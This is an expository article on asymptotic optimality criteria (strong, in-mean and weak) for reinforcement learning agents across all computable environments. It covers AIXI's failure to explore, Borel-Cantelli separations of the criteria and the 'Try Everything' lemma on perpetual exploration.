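# Asymptotic optimality across all computable environments: which criteria an agent can meet

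## Agents, computable environments and discounted value

Asymptotic optimality is a standard for agents that learn by trial and error. An agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment cannot act optimally at once, because it has to spend time finding out what its actions do. In the long run, it might still come to act as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. This is easy to achieve for narrow classes of environments, such as rows of slot machines with fixed odds. It is hard for the class of all environments that a computer program could describe. What an agent can achieve in that class depends on how one defines "in the long run", whether the agent may act at random, how far ahead it looks, and whether a computer could run it.

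### The interaction loop

The setting is general reinforcement learning, where time runs in discrete steps. At step t the agent takes an action a_t, then receives an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements, its observations are camera and sensor data, and a human supervisor might supply the rewards.

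There are only finitely many possible actions and observations. This assumption and the limits on the reward are mild, since shifting or stretching any bounded reward scale into the range from 0 to 1 does not change the ranking of the agent's options. Together with the discounting described below, these assumptions guarantee that a best way of acting always exists.

An environment is a rule that gives the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. It is deterministic if the rule fixes them and stochastic if the rule gives only their probabilities. A learning agent can rule out a deterministic hypothesis after one wrong prediction, but an unlikely observation only makes a stochastic hypothesis less credible.

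A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action based on the history. It too can be deterministic, fixing the action, or randomised, assigning a probability to each possible action. For example, a randomised policy might pick an action at random with probability 1/t at step t and otherwise take the action that looks best. One of the main results depends on allowing randomised policies.

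### Computable environments

An environment is computable if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, can compute its rule. For a stochastic environment, the machine must compute the probabilities to any desired accuracy.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, which defined two of the criteria at issue, gave a philosophical reason for considering all computable environments and no larger class. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that one could intuitively call computable. Applied to physics, it becomes the stronger claim that the universe is computable, perhaps with the help of a source of random noise. Anyone who accepts that claim has no reason to consider a larger class. Leike supports the claim by noting that a system of finite volume and finite energy can hold only a finite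 amount of information and can change state only finitely often per second. The claim has opponents, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, mention the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require physics that no computer could simulate.

Computable environments are also mathematically convenient. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so one can list them all, and an agent can give every computable environment some positive degree of belief. An agent could not do that for the class of all environments.

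The class of computable environments is far wider than the classes most reinforcement learning research studies. That research usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. Often it also assumes that the process is ergodic, meaning that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. Under both assumptions, a mistake only wastes time, and the agent can try each action in each situation as often as it likes. Lattimore and Hutter make neither assumption. A computable environment may, for example, reward an action for the first million steps and punish it from then on.

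An environment may also never bring the agent back to a situation it has met before. If the whole history counts as the state, every state occurs at most once, because the history only gets longer. Even under other definitions of state, situations may not recur. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the example of a chatbot talking to a person who never returns to the same state as the conversation goes on. Such an agent cannot learn by repeating an experiment under identical conditions.

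Finally, the class contains traps, situations from which no policy can recover the reward that was available before. The simplest example appears in Hutter (2000), *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. There are two environments and two actions, a and b, and only the agent's first choice affects its reward. In one environment, choosing a gives reward 1 forever and choosing b gives reward 0 forever; in the other, the rewards are swapped. Whichever action an agent chooses, it receives reward 0 forever in one of the environments. It is therefore unreasonable to require that a learner collect nearly as much reward over its whole life as an informed agent would in every environment. The criteria for asymptotic optimality instead compare the two from the present onward, starting from the history that the learner has produced.

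### Discounting, value and the effective horizon

An infinite sum of rewards can be infinite, and then it is useless for comparing policies. The usual remedy is a discount function, a list of weights γ_1, γ_2, γ_3 and so on, none of them negative, whose sum is finite. The weight γ_t states how much the reward at step t counts. The weight that remains from step t onward is

Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} + …

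and for questions about the limit it has to stay above zero, or the agent would at some point have nothing left to care about.

The value of a policy π at step t is the expected discounted reward from now on, divided by the remaining weight:

V_t^π = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | history]

The expectation E averages over the chance in the environment and, if the policy is randomised, over the chance in the policy. The result always lies between 0 and 1. The optimal value V_t^opt is the highest value that any policy could reach from the same history in the same environment. The difference between the two is the gap:

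D_t = V_t^opt − V_t^π

Asymptotic optimality asks that D_t become small, and the next section makes that precise in three ways.

Dividing by Γ_t does not change which policy is best at a given step, since it divides every policy's score by the same number. But without the division, every agent would count as asymptotically optimal. The weights have a finite sum, so the remaining weight Γ_t shrinks to zero. Every policy's undivided score lies between 0 and Γ_t, so the undivided gap between any agent and the best policy also shrinks to zero. For example, if γ_t = 0.9^t and an agent collects 0 at every step from step 100 on when it could have collected 1, its undivided gap is less than 0.0003 from then on, but its normalised gap remains 1, the largest possible.

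How far ahead an agent looks depends on how quickly the remaining weight shrinks. The effective horizon H_t(ε) is the smallest number of steps h for which Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t is at most ε, so at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight lies beyond the next h steps. If two policies act alike for the next H_t(ε) steps, their values differ by at most ε, whatever they do afterwards. The horizon can behave differently under different discount functions, as three examples show.

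The most common choice is geometric discounting, γ_t = γ^t for a fixed γ below 1, which gives Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t = γ^h. With γ = 0.9, this ratio first drops below one tenth at h = 22, so at any time t, 90% of the remaining weight lies within the next 22 steps. A horizon is called bounded if, for each ε, it stays below some fixed number at all time steps.

For γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), by contrast, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the sum from t onward telescopes to Γ_t = 1/t. The ratio Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t is then t/(t+h), which reaches one half at h = t. Half of the remaining weight therefore lies within the next t steps, and 90% lies within the next 9t.

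The discount γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t lies between the two. Replacing the sum by an integral gives Γ_t ≈ 2e^(−√t), and solving for the horizon gives H_t(ε) ≈ 2√t·ln(1/ε) + (ln(1/ε))². The first term dominates for large t, so the horizon grows like √t, which is unbounded but slower than the growth of the agent's age.

| Steps that hold 90% of the remaining weight | at t = 100 | at t = 10,000 | at t = 1,000,000 |
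|---|---|---|---|
| γ_t = 0.9^t | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t | about 51 | about 466 | about 4,610 |
| γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)) | 900 | 90,000 | 9,000,000 |

One reason to allow a growing horizon is that people's horizons seem to grow too. Lattimore and Hutter point out that people generally become less short-sighted as they grow older, and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, suggests that a person of age k rarely plans for more than about the next k years. The stronger reason to allow a growing horizon is that, in some cases, the choice of discount function determines whether an asymptotically optimal agent exists.

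### Learning by Bayes' rule

An agent that does not know its environment can express its initial degrees of belief as a prior, which assigns a positive weight w(ν) to every environment ν in the class, with the weights adding up to 1. The agent's overall forecast is the Bayesian mixture ξ, which assigns each observation the weighted average of the probabilities it has under the individual environments.

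As the history grows, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior. It multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of what was observed under that environment, then divides by the total so that the weights again add up to 1. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two environments. In the first, pressing a button yields reward 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0; in the second, the probability is 0.5. If the agent presses the button and gets 1, the weights become 0.9/1.4 ≈ 0.64 and 0.5/1.4 ≈ 0.36.

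Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new weights from the old, which is the sum over environments of the new weight times the logarithm of the new weight divided by the old. In the example, the reward of 1 gives about 0.06 bits. A reward of 0 would have given about 0.35 bits, because it is strong evidence against the first environment and shifts the weights to 1/6 and 5/6. Before acting, an agent can average the information gain over the possible outcomes to estimate how much it is likely to learn from an action.

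A Bayesian agent of this kind learns to predict correctly the consequences of the actions it actually takes, provided the true environment μ is in its class. The mixture is a sum that includes the term w(μ)·μ, so it assigns any sequence of events at least w(μ) times its true probability. The ratio of the true probability to the mixture's probability therefore never exceeds 1/w(μ), but it grows on average at every step where the mixture's forecast is worse than μ's. This limits the expected errors, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and summed over all time, to at most ln(1/w(μ)). Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink to zero. Leike extends the result to values, showing that when the agent follows any policy, the difference between the value the mixture predicts for that policy and its true value converges to zero with probability 1.

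The guarantee does not cover actions the agent never tries. For example, suppose an agent can go left or right. Left has always given a reward of 1/2, and the agent is sure it always will. Right gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and one try would settle which. With γ = 0.9, an agent that maximizes expected reward will try right only if it thinks the chance of the good case is above 1/11. Below that, it goes left forever and never observes anything that would change its belief about right. If right in fact gives 1, the agent gets 1/2 less than it could at every step, even though every prediction it tests is correct. To find out, it would have to explore, which means taking an action that looks suboptimal given what it knows but could reveal something new.

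### AIXI and Hutter's conjecture

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, applies this scheme to the widest class, maximising expected reward under a Bayesian mixture containing all computable environments. The prior favours simple environments, giving one whose shortest program is K bits long a weight of about 2^(−K). The length of that program depends somewhat on the programming language, so there are many versions of AIXI. No computer can run any of them, but they are of interest because they show what an ideal Bayesian learner could do. AIXI has no separate exploration rule and explores when it expects the knowledge to bring enough later reward to make up for any reward lost by exploring.

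Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", in the sense that no other program would learn or solve problems significantly faster. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proposes a test that compares AIXI's action at each step with the one an agent that knew the environment would take from the same history, and counts the disagreements. AIXI would be asymptotically optimal if the share of wrong decisions went to zero. A fatal first move then counts as one error, which Hutter thought fairer than penalizing the agent for all the reward it lost afterwards. He also noted that each error could be weighted by the value lost. He limited his claim to problems "of relevance" because strange environments might spoil the result. He also saw that good forecasts for the action taken are not enough if forecasts for untried actions stay wrong.

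Lattimore and Hutter restate the conjecture without its earlier qualification, as the claim that AIXI becomes optimal on average over time in every computable stochastic environment. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, had meanwhile come to see the main problem as finding a definition of optimality that is strong enough to be meaningful but still possible to satisfy. A year later, Laurent Orseau proved that the conjecture is false because AIXI eventually stops exploring. His proof left open whether some other agent could succeed.

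## Strong, in-mean and weak optimality: definitions and differences

Whether another agent can succeed where AIXI fails depends on what counts as success. All the definitions in use start from the gap D_t between the optimal value and the policy's value, both taken from the history that the policy itself has produced. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, describes this as comparing the agent with the optimal policy "were it put in the same situation". In the earlier example of two environments where the first action determines every reward, an agent that chooses wrongly has a gap of 1 at step 1, since the right choice would have earned it reward 1 forever. From step 2 on its gap is 0, because no policy could earn anything from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically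 Optimal Agent* that an agent is acting optimally once it is in a trap.

The gap at step t also depends on later mistakes, because a policy's value at t depends on everything the policy will do from then on. With γ_t = 0.9^t, a mistake at step s that loses the agent one unit of reward adds 0.1 to the gap at step s, 0.09 to the gap one step earlier and about 0.035 to the gap ten steps earlier. Over all the steps up to s, these amounts total at most 1.

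The gap D_t varies from one run to another because the history depends on chance. But given the history, D_t averages over the chance events still to come. Suppose an agent is about to toss a coin to decide whether to do something foolish. Before the toss, the gap includes the loss from the foolish act weighted by its probability. Once the coin has landed badly and the agent has to follow through, the gap includes the full loss.

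### The three criteria

Since D_t is random, there are several ways for it to "tend to zero". Three of them give the criteria, each of which has to hold in every environment of the class:

- Strong asymptotic optimality: D_t → 0 with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: E[D_t] → 0.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_t)/t → 0 with probability 1.

The three criteria differ in how they limit the gap when the same policy runs many times in the same environment. Under strong optimality, the gap in practically every run eventually drops below any given size and stays there. Under optimality in mean, the average gap across runs does the same, but individual runs may keep having large gaps. Under weak optimality, practically every run may have large gaps forever, as long as they take up a share of the time that shrinks toward zero.

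Lattimore and Hutter defined the strong and weak criteria for deterministic policies in deterministic environments, where the phrase "with probability 1" is unnecessary. They thought the strong definition natural and the weak one somewhat arbitrary. The weak criterion uses an average because they believed that an agent has to make serious errors to learn its environment, so a criterion should permit a vanishing fraction of them. A stricter criterion could require the number of serious errors in the first n steps to grow more slowly than log n, rather than more slowly than n. They chose the loosest version that made sense to them, but even that was too strict for some discount functions.

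The criteria are difficult to meet because an asymptotically optimal agent needs one policy that works in every environment. In any single environment they are trivial, because the policy that is optimal there has a gap of zero from the start. An agent with a single policy can still learn, since the policy can respond differently as the history grows.

None of the criteria limits how long the gap may take to become small. It may take a thousand steps in one environment and a trillion in another, and for an infinite class there may be no single step by which the gap is small in every environment.

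Leike lists a fourth criterion, asymptotic optimality in probability, which requires the probability that D_t exceeds ε to tend to zero for every ε > 0. It is equivalent to optimality in mean, because the gap always lies between 0 and 1. Two inequalities show this:

P(D_t > ε) ≤ E[D_t]/ε and E[D_t] ≤ ε + P(D_t > ε)

The left-hand inequality implies that a small mean makes large gaps improbable. The right-hand inequality holds because the gap is either at most ε or between ε and 1. The equivalence would fail without an upper bound. For example, a quantity that equals t with probability 1/t and is otherwise 0 tends to zero in probability, but its mean is always 1.

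Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2017) compare optimality in mean with the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees of learning theory in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*. If an agent is optimal in mean, then for any positive ε and δ, the probability that it falls short of the optimal value by more than ε eventually drops below δ and stays there. A standard PAC guarantee would also state how many steps this takes, but they think such rates are likely impossible for environment classes this large.

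### Which criterion implies which

Strong optimality implies the other two. For weak optimality, suppose that the gap stays below ε after step T. The first T gaps add up to at most T, so the average over t steps is at most T/t + ε, and T/t tends to zero as t grows. For optimality in mean, if D_t tends to zero with probability 1, then the probability that it exceeds ε at step t or any later step falls to zero as t grows. D_t therefore converges to zero in probability, and hence in mean.

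Optimality in mean and weak optimality overlap, but neither implies the other. Under both, the expected running average of the gap tends to zero. Optimality in mean also requires the expected gap to be small at every late step, while weak optimality allows rare exceptions. Weak optimality requires the running average to tend to zero within each run, whereas optimality in mean requires only that it be small in most runs at any given late step.

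The Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two standard results of probability theory, help distinguish the criteria. They concern an infinite list of events with probabilities p_1, p_2, p_3 and so on.

By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. This is because the sum equals the expected number of events that happen, which would be infinite if there were a positive probability that infinitely many happen.

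If events are independent and their probabilities p_t have an infinite sum, then infinitely many of them happen with probability 1. This is the second Borel–Cantelli lemma. The probability that none of the events from n to N happens is (1 − p_n)···(1 − p_N), which is at most e^(−(p_n + … + p_N)). This tends to zero as N grows, so for every n, at least one event from n onward happens with probability 1. The lemma's conclusion can fail without independence. Suppose a single random number U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and event t is that U is below 1/t. The probabilities 1/t have an infinite sum, but no event happens once t exceeds 1/U.

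With these lemmas, three gap sequences are enough to separate the criteria. In each, the gap is 0 except where the table lists it as 1.

| When the gap is 1 | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | no | no | yes |
| (b) Throughout the block from step 2^k to step 2^(k+1) − 1, with probability 1/k, independently for each k ≥ 1 | no | yes | no |
| (c) At step t with probability 1/t, independently for each t | no | yes | yes |

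Sequence (a) is deterministic, so its expected gap equals the gap itself, which returns to 1 at every power of two and therefore does not tend to zero. The running average does tend to zero, because by step t the gap has been 1 at most log₂ t + 1 times. After a million steps, the average is 20 in a million.

In sequence (b), the expected gap throughout block k is 1/k. It tends to zero slowly, and is still about 0.05 at step 1,000,000. But the probabilities 1/k have an infinite sum, so by the second lemma there are infinitely many bad blocks. Each block is longer than all the time before it, so at the end of a bad block, more than half of all steps so far have had a gap of 1. The running average therefore rises above 1/2 infinitely often.

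In sequence (c), the expected gap at step t is 1/t, which tends to zero. But the gap is 1 infinitely often by the second lemma, so the sequence is not strongly optimal. The proof that it is weakly optimal starts from the expected number of steps before 2^(k+1) with a gap of 1, which is at most k + 2. The probability that the actual number exceeds ε·2^k is therefore at most (k + 2)/(ε·2^k). These probabilities have a finite sum, so the number exceeds ε·2^k for only finitely many k by the first lemma. Every step in block k comes at time 2^k or later, so the running average is at most ε in all but finitely many blocks.

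If the probability in sequence (c) were 1/t² instead of 1/t, the sum would be finite, about 1.64. The gap would then be 1 only finitely many times, and the sequence would meet all three criteria. Strong optimality therefore depends on how fast the probability of a large gap falls, while optimality in mean only requires that this probability fall to zero.

### The same patterns in two bandits

A real gap under geometric discounting could not jump between 0 and 1 like this, because a mistake lowers the value several steps before it happens, and a single mistake removes only part of the value. But simple policies can produce the same patterns in a bandit, an environment where the agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with fixed odds.

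Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use a bandit with one arm that always pays 0 and another that always pays 1. Their policy pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good arm at all other steps. Its regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy, grows only logarithmically and is 20 after a million steps. But under geometric discounting, the gap at every power of two is at least 1 − γ, which is 0.1 for γ = 0.9. As in sequence (a), the running average of the gap tends to zero, but the gap itself does not converge. An agent can therefore have very low regret without being optimal in mean.

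The result depends on the discount function. Under γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), each step carries a smaller share of the remaining weight than the one before, so the same policy's gap is only about 0.0013 at step 1,024 and tends to zero. Isolated mistakes therefore stop mattering in the limit if the agent's horizon keeps growing, but not if it is bounded.

Sequence (b) also has a counterpart in this bandit. At the start of block k, the agent picks an arm, choosing the bad one with probability 1/k, and pulls it until the block ends. With γ = 0.9, the gap in a bad block stays above 0.9 until about 22 steps before the end. The expected gap tends to zero, but the running average of the actual gap keeps returning to nearly 1/2.

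In the bandit of Cohen and colleagues, the environment is also random. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3; otherwise the reward is 0. The optimal value is 2/3, and each pull of the worse arm yields 1/3 less on average. Under geometric discounting, strong optimality here means that in practically every run, the policy's probability of choosing the better arm, given the history, tends to 1. Weak optimality means that the share of pulls that go to the better arm tends to 1.

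Suppose an agent pulls the worse arm with probability 3% at every step. Its gap is always 0.01, so it fails all three criteria. If it instead pulls the worse arm with probability 1/t at step t, its gap is at most 1/(3t), and it meets all three criteria in this environment. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, it still pulls the worse arm infinitely often. The gap shrinks to zero anyway because it depends on the probability of pulling the worse arm at each step, whether or not the agent then pulls it.

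Cohen and colleagues say the key advantage of randomised policies is that they can explore infinitely often while their exploration probability goes to zero. Lattimore and Hutter had described a strongly optimal agent as one that must eventually stop exploring. That is true of a deterministic policy in this bandit, since every planned pull of the worse arm makes the gap at least (1 − γ)/3, but not of randomised policies.

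Choosing at random when to explore does not make an agent strongly optimal if each random choice commits it to a further bad action. Suppose the agent pulls the worse arm with probability 1/t at each even step t, repeats that pull at the next step, and otherwise pulls the better arm. After the random pull, the second is certain, so with γ = 0.9 the gap is at least 0.033. By the second lemma this happens infinitely often, so the policy is not strongly optimal. It is still optimal in mean and weakly optimal, because these pairs of pulls become ever less likely and take up a vanishing share of the time. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis about the environment at random and acts on it for a while, fails to be strongly optimal for a similar reason.

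### When nothing is random

A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment can produce only one history, so the gap at each step is a fixed number. Convergence in mean and convergence with probability 1 are then both ordinary convergence. Strong optimality and optimality in mean are therefore equivalent in this case, and only weak optimality is easier to meet.

The class of all computable environments includes deterministic ones, so a deterministic policy that fails to be strongly optimal in even one deterministic environment also fails to be optimal in mean. Lattimore and Hutter prove their impossibility theorem for strong optimality using deterministic environments, so, as Leike notes, the theorem also rules out optimality in mean for deterministic policies.

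### Self-optimising policies

Strong optimality resembles an older property that *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) calls "self-optimizing". A policy is self-optimizing if its value converges to the optimal value with probability 1 in every environment of the class, where the probability is over past observations and the past actions are arbitrary. Such a policy has to do well even if someone else chose all the earlier actions badly, whereas a strongly optimal agent has to do well only on histories it has produced itself, and it can explore early to make them informative.

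The earlier left-or-right choice, where left always gives a reward of 1/2 and right gives either always 1 or always 0, shows how much this adds. An agent can easily achieve strong optimality by trying right once and then keeping to the better option. But suppose every move so far has been left, and γ = 0.9. Going right now loses 0.05 in value if right gives 0, and going left now loses at least 0.05 if right gives 1. A randomised policy can only divide this loss between the two cases, so its gap from the optimal value is at least 0.025 in one of them, however late it is. Therefore, no policy is self-optimising for this class of two environments. Under γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), the loss from a single trial shrinks to zero over time, and self-optimising policies exist.

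Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe the property as roughly "off-policy asymptotic optimality", where "off-policy" refers to histories that another policy produced. They prove that their agent is strongly optimal up to an arbitrarily small tolerance but not necessarily self-optimising.

Hutter proved that if a class has any self-optimising policies at all, the Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward under the mixture is self-optimising too. The argument is short. At each step, the Bayesian policy maximises the average of its values in the different environments, weighted by the current beliefs w_t. No other policy can therefore have a smaller weighted average gap. Since the true environment μ contributes one term to that average,

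w_t(μ) · (Bayesian policy's gap in μ) ≤ Σ_ν w_t(ν) · (other policy's gap in ν)

If the other policy's gap tends to zero in every environment, the right-hand side tends to zero. With probability 1, the belief w_t(μ) in the true environment μ stays above some positive number, so the Bayesian policy's gap in μ also tends to zero.

The theorem does not contradict Orseau's proof that AIXI fails, because AIXI would not have to be optimal even if some other agent were asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. To show that the Bayesian agent succeeds on its own, the theorem requires other policies that do well on the history that the Bayesian agent produces. An agent that is optimal only on its own history does not provide them. It shows only that a Bayesian agent would act optimally if it took over that agent's history, including the results of all its exploration. Leike writes that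 the theorem has caused "great confusion" because Hutter's later book was not explicit about the histories.

### Loose labels in the literature

Papers do not always use these terms consistently. In 2016 Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, but they explicitly left open whether it is also weakly optimal. Sequence (b) shows why weak optimality does not follow from optimality in mean. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues nevertheless wrote that Leike and colleagues had shown Thompson sampling to be weakly optimal in all computable environments, and in 2020 they again described it as weakly optimal.

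Lattimore and Hutter state the refuted conjecture about AIXI in terms of weak optimality, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents it as a conjecture about strong optimality. It is false either way, because Leike's version of Orseau's theorem gives a computable environment in which AIXI's gap equals 1/2 at every step from some point on. AIXI therefore meets none of the three criteria.

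## Why an optimal learner must keep exploring forever

AIXI fails all three criteria because it eventually stops exploring. Almost any agent that permanently gives up on some course of action also fails them, because giving up is a mistake in at least one computable environment.

### A button that might start to work

Suppose an agent can either wait or press a button. In the true environment μ, waiting always pays 1/2 and pressing always pays 0. Future rewards count with γ = 0.9. The agent presses the button a few times, gets nothing, and never presses it again after step 1,000. In μ that is the right decision, but it is the wrong one in another environment:

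1. Let ν behave exactly like μ until the agent presses the button at some step after 1,000. That press pays 1, and so does every later step, whatever the agent does.
2. ν is computable. A program for μ needs only a few extra lines to detect the press and change the reward.
3. Since the agent never presses after step 1,000, it receives the same rewards in ν as in μ. Its policy depends only on the history, so it acts the same way in both.
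4. In ν, a single press would secure a reward of 1 forever. The agent goes on collecting 1/2, so its gap is 1/2 at every step after 1,000, and it meets none of the three criteria.

ν is an unlocking environment: it behaves exactly like another environment until the agent performs a certain sequence of actions, after which it pays more. One extra press at step 2,000 would solve the problem in ν, but not in the environment where the button works only after step 2,000. The agent can escape only by never giving up on the button, although its presses may become rarer and rarer.

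This argument also applies to uncomputable agents, because ν only has to detect a press, not predict the agent. We do not need to know in advance when the agent will stop, because the class contains an unlocking environment for every possible stopping time.

The argument also applies to randomised agents. If such an agent has a positive probability of giving up, there is some step T after which it has a positive probability of never pressing again, and T can replace 1,000 in ν. Any chance that the agent will press later raises its value in ν. But on the runs where it never presses after T, the probability of a later press, given the history, tends to zero by Lévy's zero–one law. On those runs its value in ν therefore tends to 1/2, while the optimal value stays at 1.

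### The Try Everything lemma

Cohen and colleagues turn this argument into a general result, the "Try Everything" lemma. It uses the following terms:

- A context is a set of histories, such as all histories in which the latest observation was a red light. The agent is in the context whenever its history so far belongs to the set.
- A context is decidable if a computer program can always determine whether a given history belongs to it.
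- An agent executes a deterministic policy for m consecutive steps if it takes the action prescribed by that policy at each of them.

Suppose a decidable context occurs infinitely often. Then with probability 1, for any computable deterministic policy and any number m, a strongly optimal agent will infinitely often start from that context and follow the policy for m consecutive steps. The lemma assumes that the true environment satisfies "No Heaven", which means that the agent's value stays below 1 by some margin in the long run.

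For a fixed number n, let ν be an environment that is identical to the true environment μ until the agent takes the last step of its nth completion of the m-step sequence. From that step onward, ν gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent is "on the brink" when it has completed the sequence n − 1 times and is one step away from completing it again.

The first part shows that the agent is on the brink only finitely often. Suppose it were there infinitely often. Then it must turn back every time, because taking the last step would raise the count to n and prevent any further brink for that n. On such a run, ν and μ behave identically. The optimal value in ν is 1 at every brink, since one more step unlocks the maximum reward. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap between the two values therefore exceeds a fixed size infinitely often, which contradicts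 strong optimality.

The second part is an induction on m. For m = 1, suppose the agent takes the prescribed action from the context only finitely many times, say n − 1 times. The context occurs infinitely often, and every occurrence after those n − 1 times is a brink, so there are infinitely many brinks, which contradicts the first part. For larger m, assume the result for m − 1, so that the agent completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often. If it completed all m steps only n − 1 times, every later run of m − 1 steps would end on a brink, and infinitely many brinks would again contradict the first part. Each possible value of n therefore has probability zero, and because there are only countably many values, their total probability is also zero.

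Suppose the button might give its reward only on the thirtieth press in a row. With γ = 0.9, that prospect is worth 0.9^29 ≈ 0.05 before the first press, far less than the 1/2 from waiting. By the induction, a strongly optimal agent must still press thirty times in a row infinitely often. It must press once infinitely often, in case one press is enough. Each time it has pressed once, a second press might unlock the reward immediately, so it cannot always stop after one. The same applies after two presses, after three, and so on.

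The lemma fixes m, but an agent whose horizon grows may need longer and longer trials. Leike gives an example in which the safe action gives a reward of ε/2 per step, while the alternative gives no reward for a whole ε-effective horizon and then might give 1 per step forever. If it does, the alternative's initial value is about ε, so an agent that never tries it loses about ε/2 in value. With γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)) and ε = 0.1, a trial that starts at step 1,000 lasts 9,000 steps.

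An agent can explore infinitely often and still fail if it explores at the wrong times. Suppose it presses the button with probability 1/t at step t. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, it presses infinitely often. But if the button can work only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of presses at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and the agent has a 29% chance of pressing at none of them. Cohen and colleagues point out that making the exploration probability decline more slowly does not solve the problem, because the agent can still miss rarer events. For any computable schedule whose probabilities tend to zero, there is a list of steps so sparse that the agent presses the button at only finitely many of them.

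For deterministic agents, the need to keep exploring conflicts with strong optimality. As with the worse arm of the bandit, every planned press adds at least a fixed amount to the gap, so the agent fails to be strongly optimal whether it stops pressing or continues. Lattimore and Hutter base their impossibility proof on this conflict, which randomised agents can avoid.

"Everything" includes dangerous actions, and Cohen and colleagues use the lemma to show that such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be constantly missing out on something huge.

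### When an agent may stop

The argument fails if the agent already receives the maximum reward. If waiting gave a reward of 1 instead of 1/2, no unlocking environment could give more, so the agent could ignore the button forever and still be optimal. If waiting gave 0.95, an agent that stopped trying the button would still fail the criteria, but it would fall short of optimal by at most 0.05.

The No Heaven assumption excludes only cases in which the agent's value keeps coming arbitrarily close to 1. The agent can still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. For example, if the reward alternates between 1 and 0, the value under γ = 0.9 never exceeds 0.53. Cohen and colleagues note that if people decided to give an agent near-maximal rewards forever, and the agent could recognise this, it could stop exploring, but that would basically amount to freezing its policy. They add that the asymptotically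 optimal agents known at the time try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

An agent may also stop exploring if the class of environments is too small to contain the relevant unlocking environment. Suppose the button either never works or starts to work at some step from 1 to 500. One press at step 500 or later shows whether it works, and the agent never has to try again. Exploration can end in this way in finite classes of deterministic environments. If the button could start to work at any step, a failed press would never rule out that it starts to work later.

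The criteria require an agent to succeed in every computable environment, however implausible, including one in which a button works only on its thousandth press. An agent that fails in only one such environment does not meet them. To exclude or discount such environments, one would need a narrower class than the computable ones or a criterion that gives them less weight.

Finally, the context has to be decidable because the unlocking environment must compute whether the agent is in it. The lemma therefore does not cover a context made up of the steps t for which the t-th computer program runs forever. No program can identify those steps in general, so no computable environment can be relied on to reward a press at exactly those steps.

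### Opportunities that come rarely

Weak optimality allows mistakes that take up a vanishing share of the time, so it requires less exploration. Cohen and colleagues prove a second version of the lemma for weak optimality. In this version, the context must occur "regularly", meaning that the share of steps spent in it stays above some positive number in the long run. For example, a context that occurs at every even-numbered step is regular, but one that occurs only at steps that are powers of two is not.

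The same proof works for a single action. If the agent stopped taking the action in a regular context, it would have a large gap at a positive fraction of all steps in the unlocking environment, so its average gap could not tend to zero.

For longer sequences, the published proof has a gap. It shows that the agent cannot be on the brink at a positive share of steps, but then assumes that the agent is there only finitely often. With γ = 0.9, a button that gives its reward on the eighth press in a row is worth 0.9^7 ≈ 0.48 before the first press, slightly less than waiting. An agent that occasionally presses seven times but never eight makes a mistake only when it stops after the seventh press, and weak optimality permits that if it happens rarely enough. The weak lemma therefore seems to need an extra condition for longer sequences, for example that the whole attempt is worthwhile from its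 first step.

Even a single press is optional if the opportunities are rare enough. Suppose the button can unlock a permanent reward of 1 only at steps of the form 2^(2^k), which are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. An agent that never presses always gets 1/2. When the next opportunity is j steps away, the best policy waits for it and then presses, for a value of 1/2 + 0.9^j/2. The gap is therefore 0.9^j/2, which is 1/2 at the opportunity itself, 0.17 ten steps earlier and less than 0.05 twenty-two steps earlier.

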